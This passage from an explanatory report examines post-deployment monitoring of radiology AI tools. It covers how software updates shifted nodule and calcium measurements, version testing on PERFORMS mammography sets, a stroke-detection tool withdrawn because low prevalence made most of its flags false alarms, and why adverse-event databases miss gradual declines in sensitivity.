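The Royal College of Radiologists also describes an update to a tool that measures the volume of lung nodules. Shortly afterwards, discrepancies appeared in the number and size of the nodules it reported. An internal audit compared the versions from before and after the update on the same scans. The versions differed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up.

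The guidance gives no hospital, product or sample size for this case. It also does not specify which version was more accurate or whether the department went back to the old one. The case shows that an update can greatly change a tool's output, but not that this update made the tool worse.

Updates to measurement tools carry an additional risk because doctors compare each scan with the last one. If the old version measured last year's scan and the new version measured this year's, a nodule may appear to have grown when only the software has changed. If the new version measures 10% larger in every direction, the volume will appear about 33% larger. The hospital can check by running the old scan through the new version.

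Carey, in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, reports a better-documented example from a radiology conference. The FDA-cleared tool detects stents and measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a marker of cardiovascular risk. Researchers in Cleveland ran the old and new versions on the same 110 scans. The new version found eight of the ten stents, while the old version found none. But among patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 cases moved from the moderate to the minimal category. Radiologists preferred the old version in 58.2% of cases.

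A lower score may be correct, and radiologists' preference is a weak reference standard. Still, the update was meant to improve both functions, and a hospital that tested only stent detection would have approved it.

A fixed test set with established diagnoses makes such comparisons easier to interpret. The PERFORMS scheme in British breast screening already uses one to test human readers regularly on difficult mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports a proposal to assess AI on it as well. Researchers later ran two versions of Lunit's Insight MMG on 600 PERFORMS cases. AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, and neither AUROC nor sensitivity differed significantly. A test of this size could have missed a small decline, but it probably would have revealed a large one before any patient was affected. The results are available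 at once, whereas a missed cancer in live screening may take years to come to light.

PERFORMS is less useful for comparing AI with people. The human readers' specificity was 79.0% on these sets, compared with 95.2% for the first reader in Grampian's routine work. People who know that a test contains many cancers probably recall more women. The AI's specificity of about 88% therefore looks better beside the human figure than it would in a clinic. Comparing software versions avoids this problem, because both versions read the same images and the test setting doesn't change how they read them.

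A new version can also change what a score means. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of 737 cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the share was about 45% with both versions. A service that sends every woman with a score of 10 for closer review would need to know how many healthy women now score 10, because they account for most of its workload.

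### An accurate stroke tool that radiologists rejected

A tool can seem to have failed even when its accuracy is roughly what the manufacturer promised. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, which cause severe strokes. An American emergency department used it from 1 to 27 September 2021. It had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%, but radiologists considered it inaccurate and the hospital stopped using it.

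Only two of the 48 patients had a blockage. The tool flagged both but also raised about four false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of flags were right, but in test groups where 45% to 62% of patients had a blockage. If half of the hospital's patients had had a blockage, about 93% of flags would have been right at the same sensitivity and specificity. The lower prevalence therefore explains most of the difference, as in the earlier example of 10,000 lung scans.

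Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' view to the accuracy paradox, a cognitive bias in which people judge an accurate test to be inaccurate because most of its positive results are false. They recommend showing radiologists figures based on the prevalence in their own practice. That would have prevented the disappointment, but it's less clear that removing the tool was a mistake. Radiologists who have to respond to a flag reasonably want to know how likely it is to be right, and here one in three flags was right. The department also performed fewer than two of these scans a day, so the tool had little opportunity to help by reordering the queue. On the other hand, four false alarms in a month are a small burden if the tool ever speeds up the treatment of a stroke.

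The evidence that the tool worked as advertised is also weak. Its sensitivity of 100% was based on only two blockages, so the true value could be as low as about 16%. The American College of Radiology (2023) reported that two other stroke algorithms, both widely used, performed worse than their manufacturers' figures in certain local circumstances. When radiologists complain about false alarms, a hospital should check prevalence first, but it can't assume that prevalence fully explains them.

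### Why slow declines leave few reports

These cases came to light in different ways.

| Case | Did the output reach clinicians? | First sign of trouble | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography upgrade, Grampian | No, stored images | Jump in the AI's recall rate | Unknown, found in retrospect |
| Breast-screening threshold, London | No, silent mode | Recall rate above target | About two weeks |
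| Lung-nodule update | Apparently | Different nodule counts and sizes | "Shortly after" the update |
| Calcium-score update | No, stored scans | Comparison of two versions | Found in a planned test |
| Stroke tool | Yes | Radiologists' distrust of its flags | Less than four weeks |

The table leaves out the case of the child whose head scan waited for hours, because the Royal College of Radiologists labels it hypothetical in an appendix. The same appendix also calls it an anonymised clinical example.

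The changes in the five cases were large or produced extra flags that someone would have to deal with. A fall in sensitivity was not the first sign in any of them. A tool that gradually misses more disease creates less work for radiologists, so they have less reason to complain.

Grampian's figures show how easily such a decline could go unnoticed. The service found about 150 cancers a year. If Mia had been in use and its sensitivity for these cancers had fallen from 91% to 81%, it would have missed about 15 more a year. At a recall rate of 13%, it would have flagged about 2,400 women a year. A drop of 15 in that number is well within chance variation, so the chart that revealed the mammography upgrade would have shown nothing unusual. The two human readers would probably have found most of the 15 cancers anyway, as long as they kept reading independently, so there would have been few incidents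 to investigate.

Publication further limits which failures are reported. A sudden jump that coincides with an upgrade is easy to write up clearly because its cause is obvious, but a department has little reason to publish a paper about a disappointing tool it quietly switched off.

The lack of reports about slow decline is therefore weak evidence that it is rare, though it doesn't show that it is common. Studies that follow a tool for years, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, provide better evidence. Xi and colleagues' three-year study of a lung-clot tool is one of the few, and it found no clear trend in sensitivity.

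### What adverse-event databases add

Regulators also collect reports of harm and near misses from many hospitals, which can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would recognise. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* describes reports to FDA that health care providers might not know what stroke software was for. FDA reminded them that the software only flags suspicious scans and that an unflagged patient can still have a blockage. An audit of the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

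But these databases miss most errors, because someone has to discover that the diagnosis was wrong, know that AI was involved, suspect that it contributed and take the time to report it. None of the five cases in the table would clearly have met the American reporting threshold of death or serious injury, since three never affected care and radiologists rejected the stroke tool's false alarms. The lung-nodule update might have qualified under the broader British definition.

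An invented example shows how many errors can go unreported. A hospital performs 10,000 lung scans a year, and its clot tool misses 150 clots. Radiologists also overlook half of those, the hospital later learns of one in five of these 75 errors, and staff report one in ten of the errors it learns of as an AI incident. That makes one or two reports a year. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number of reports doubles to about three, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

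Across 100 such hospitals, reports would rise from about 150 to 300, and a national database could show that increase. But reports would rise just as much if the number of hospitals using the tool doubled, or if a news story made staff more willing to report. To tell these causes apart, the regulator would need to know how many scans the tool had read, and incident reports don't include that number.

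An incident report about imaging AI should include the scanner's software version as well as the AI tool's. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers whether they help hospitals give the regulator the software version, device identifier and error logs. In Grampian, those details would have described the AI tool, Mia, which hadn't changed. The researchers found the cause because each image carried the software version of the mammography machine that took it.
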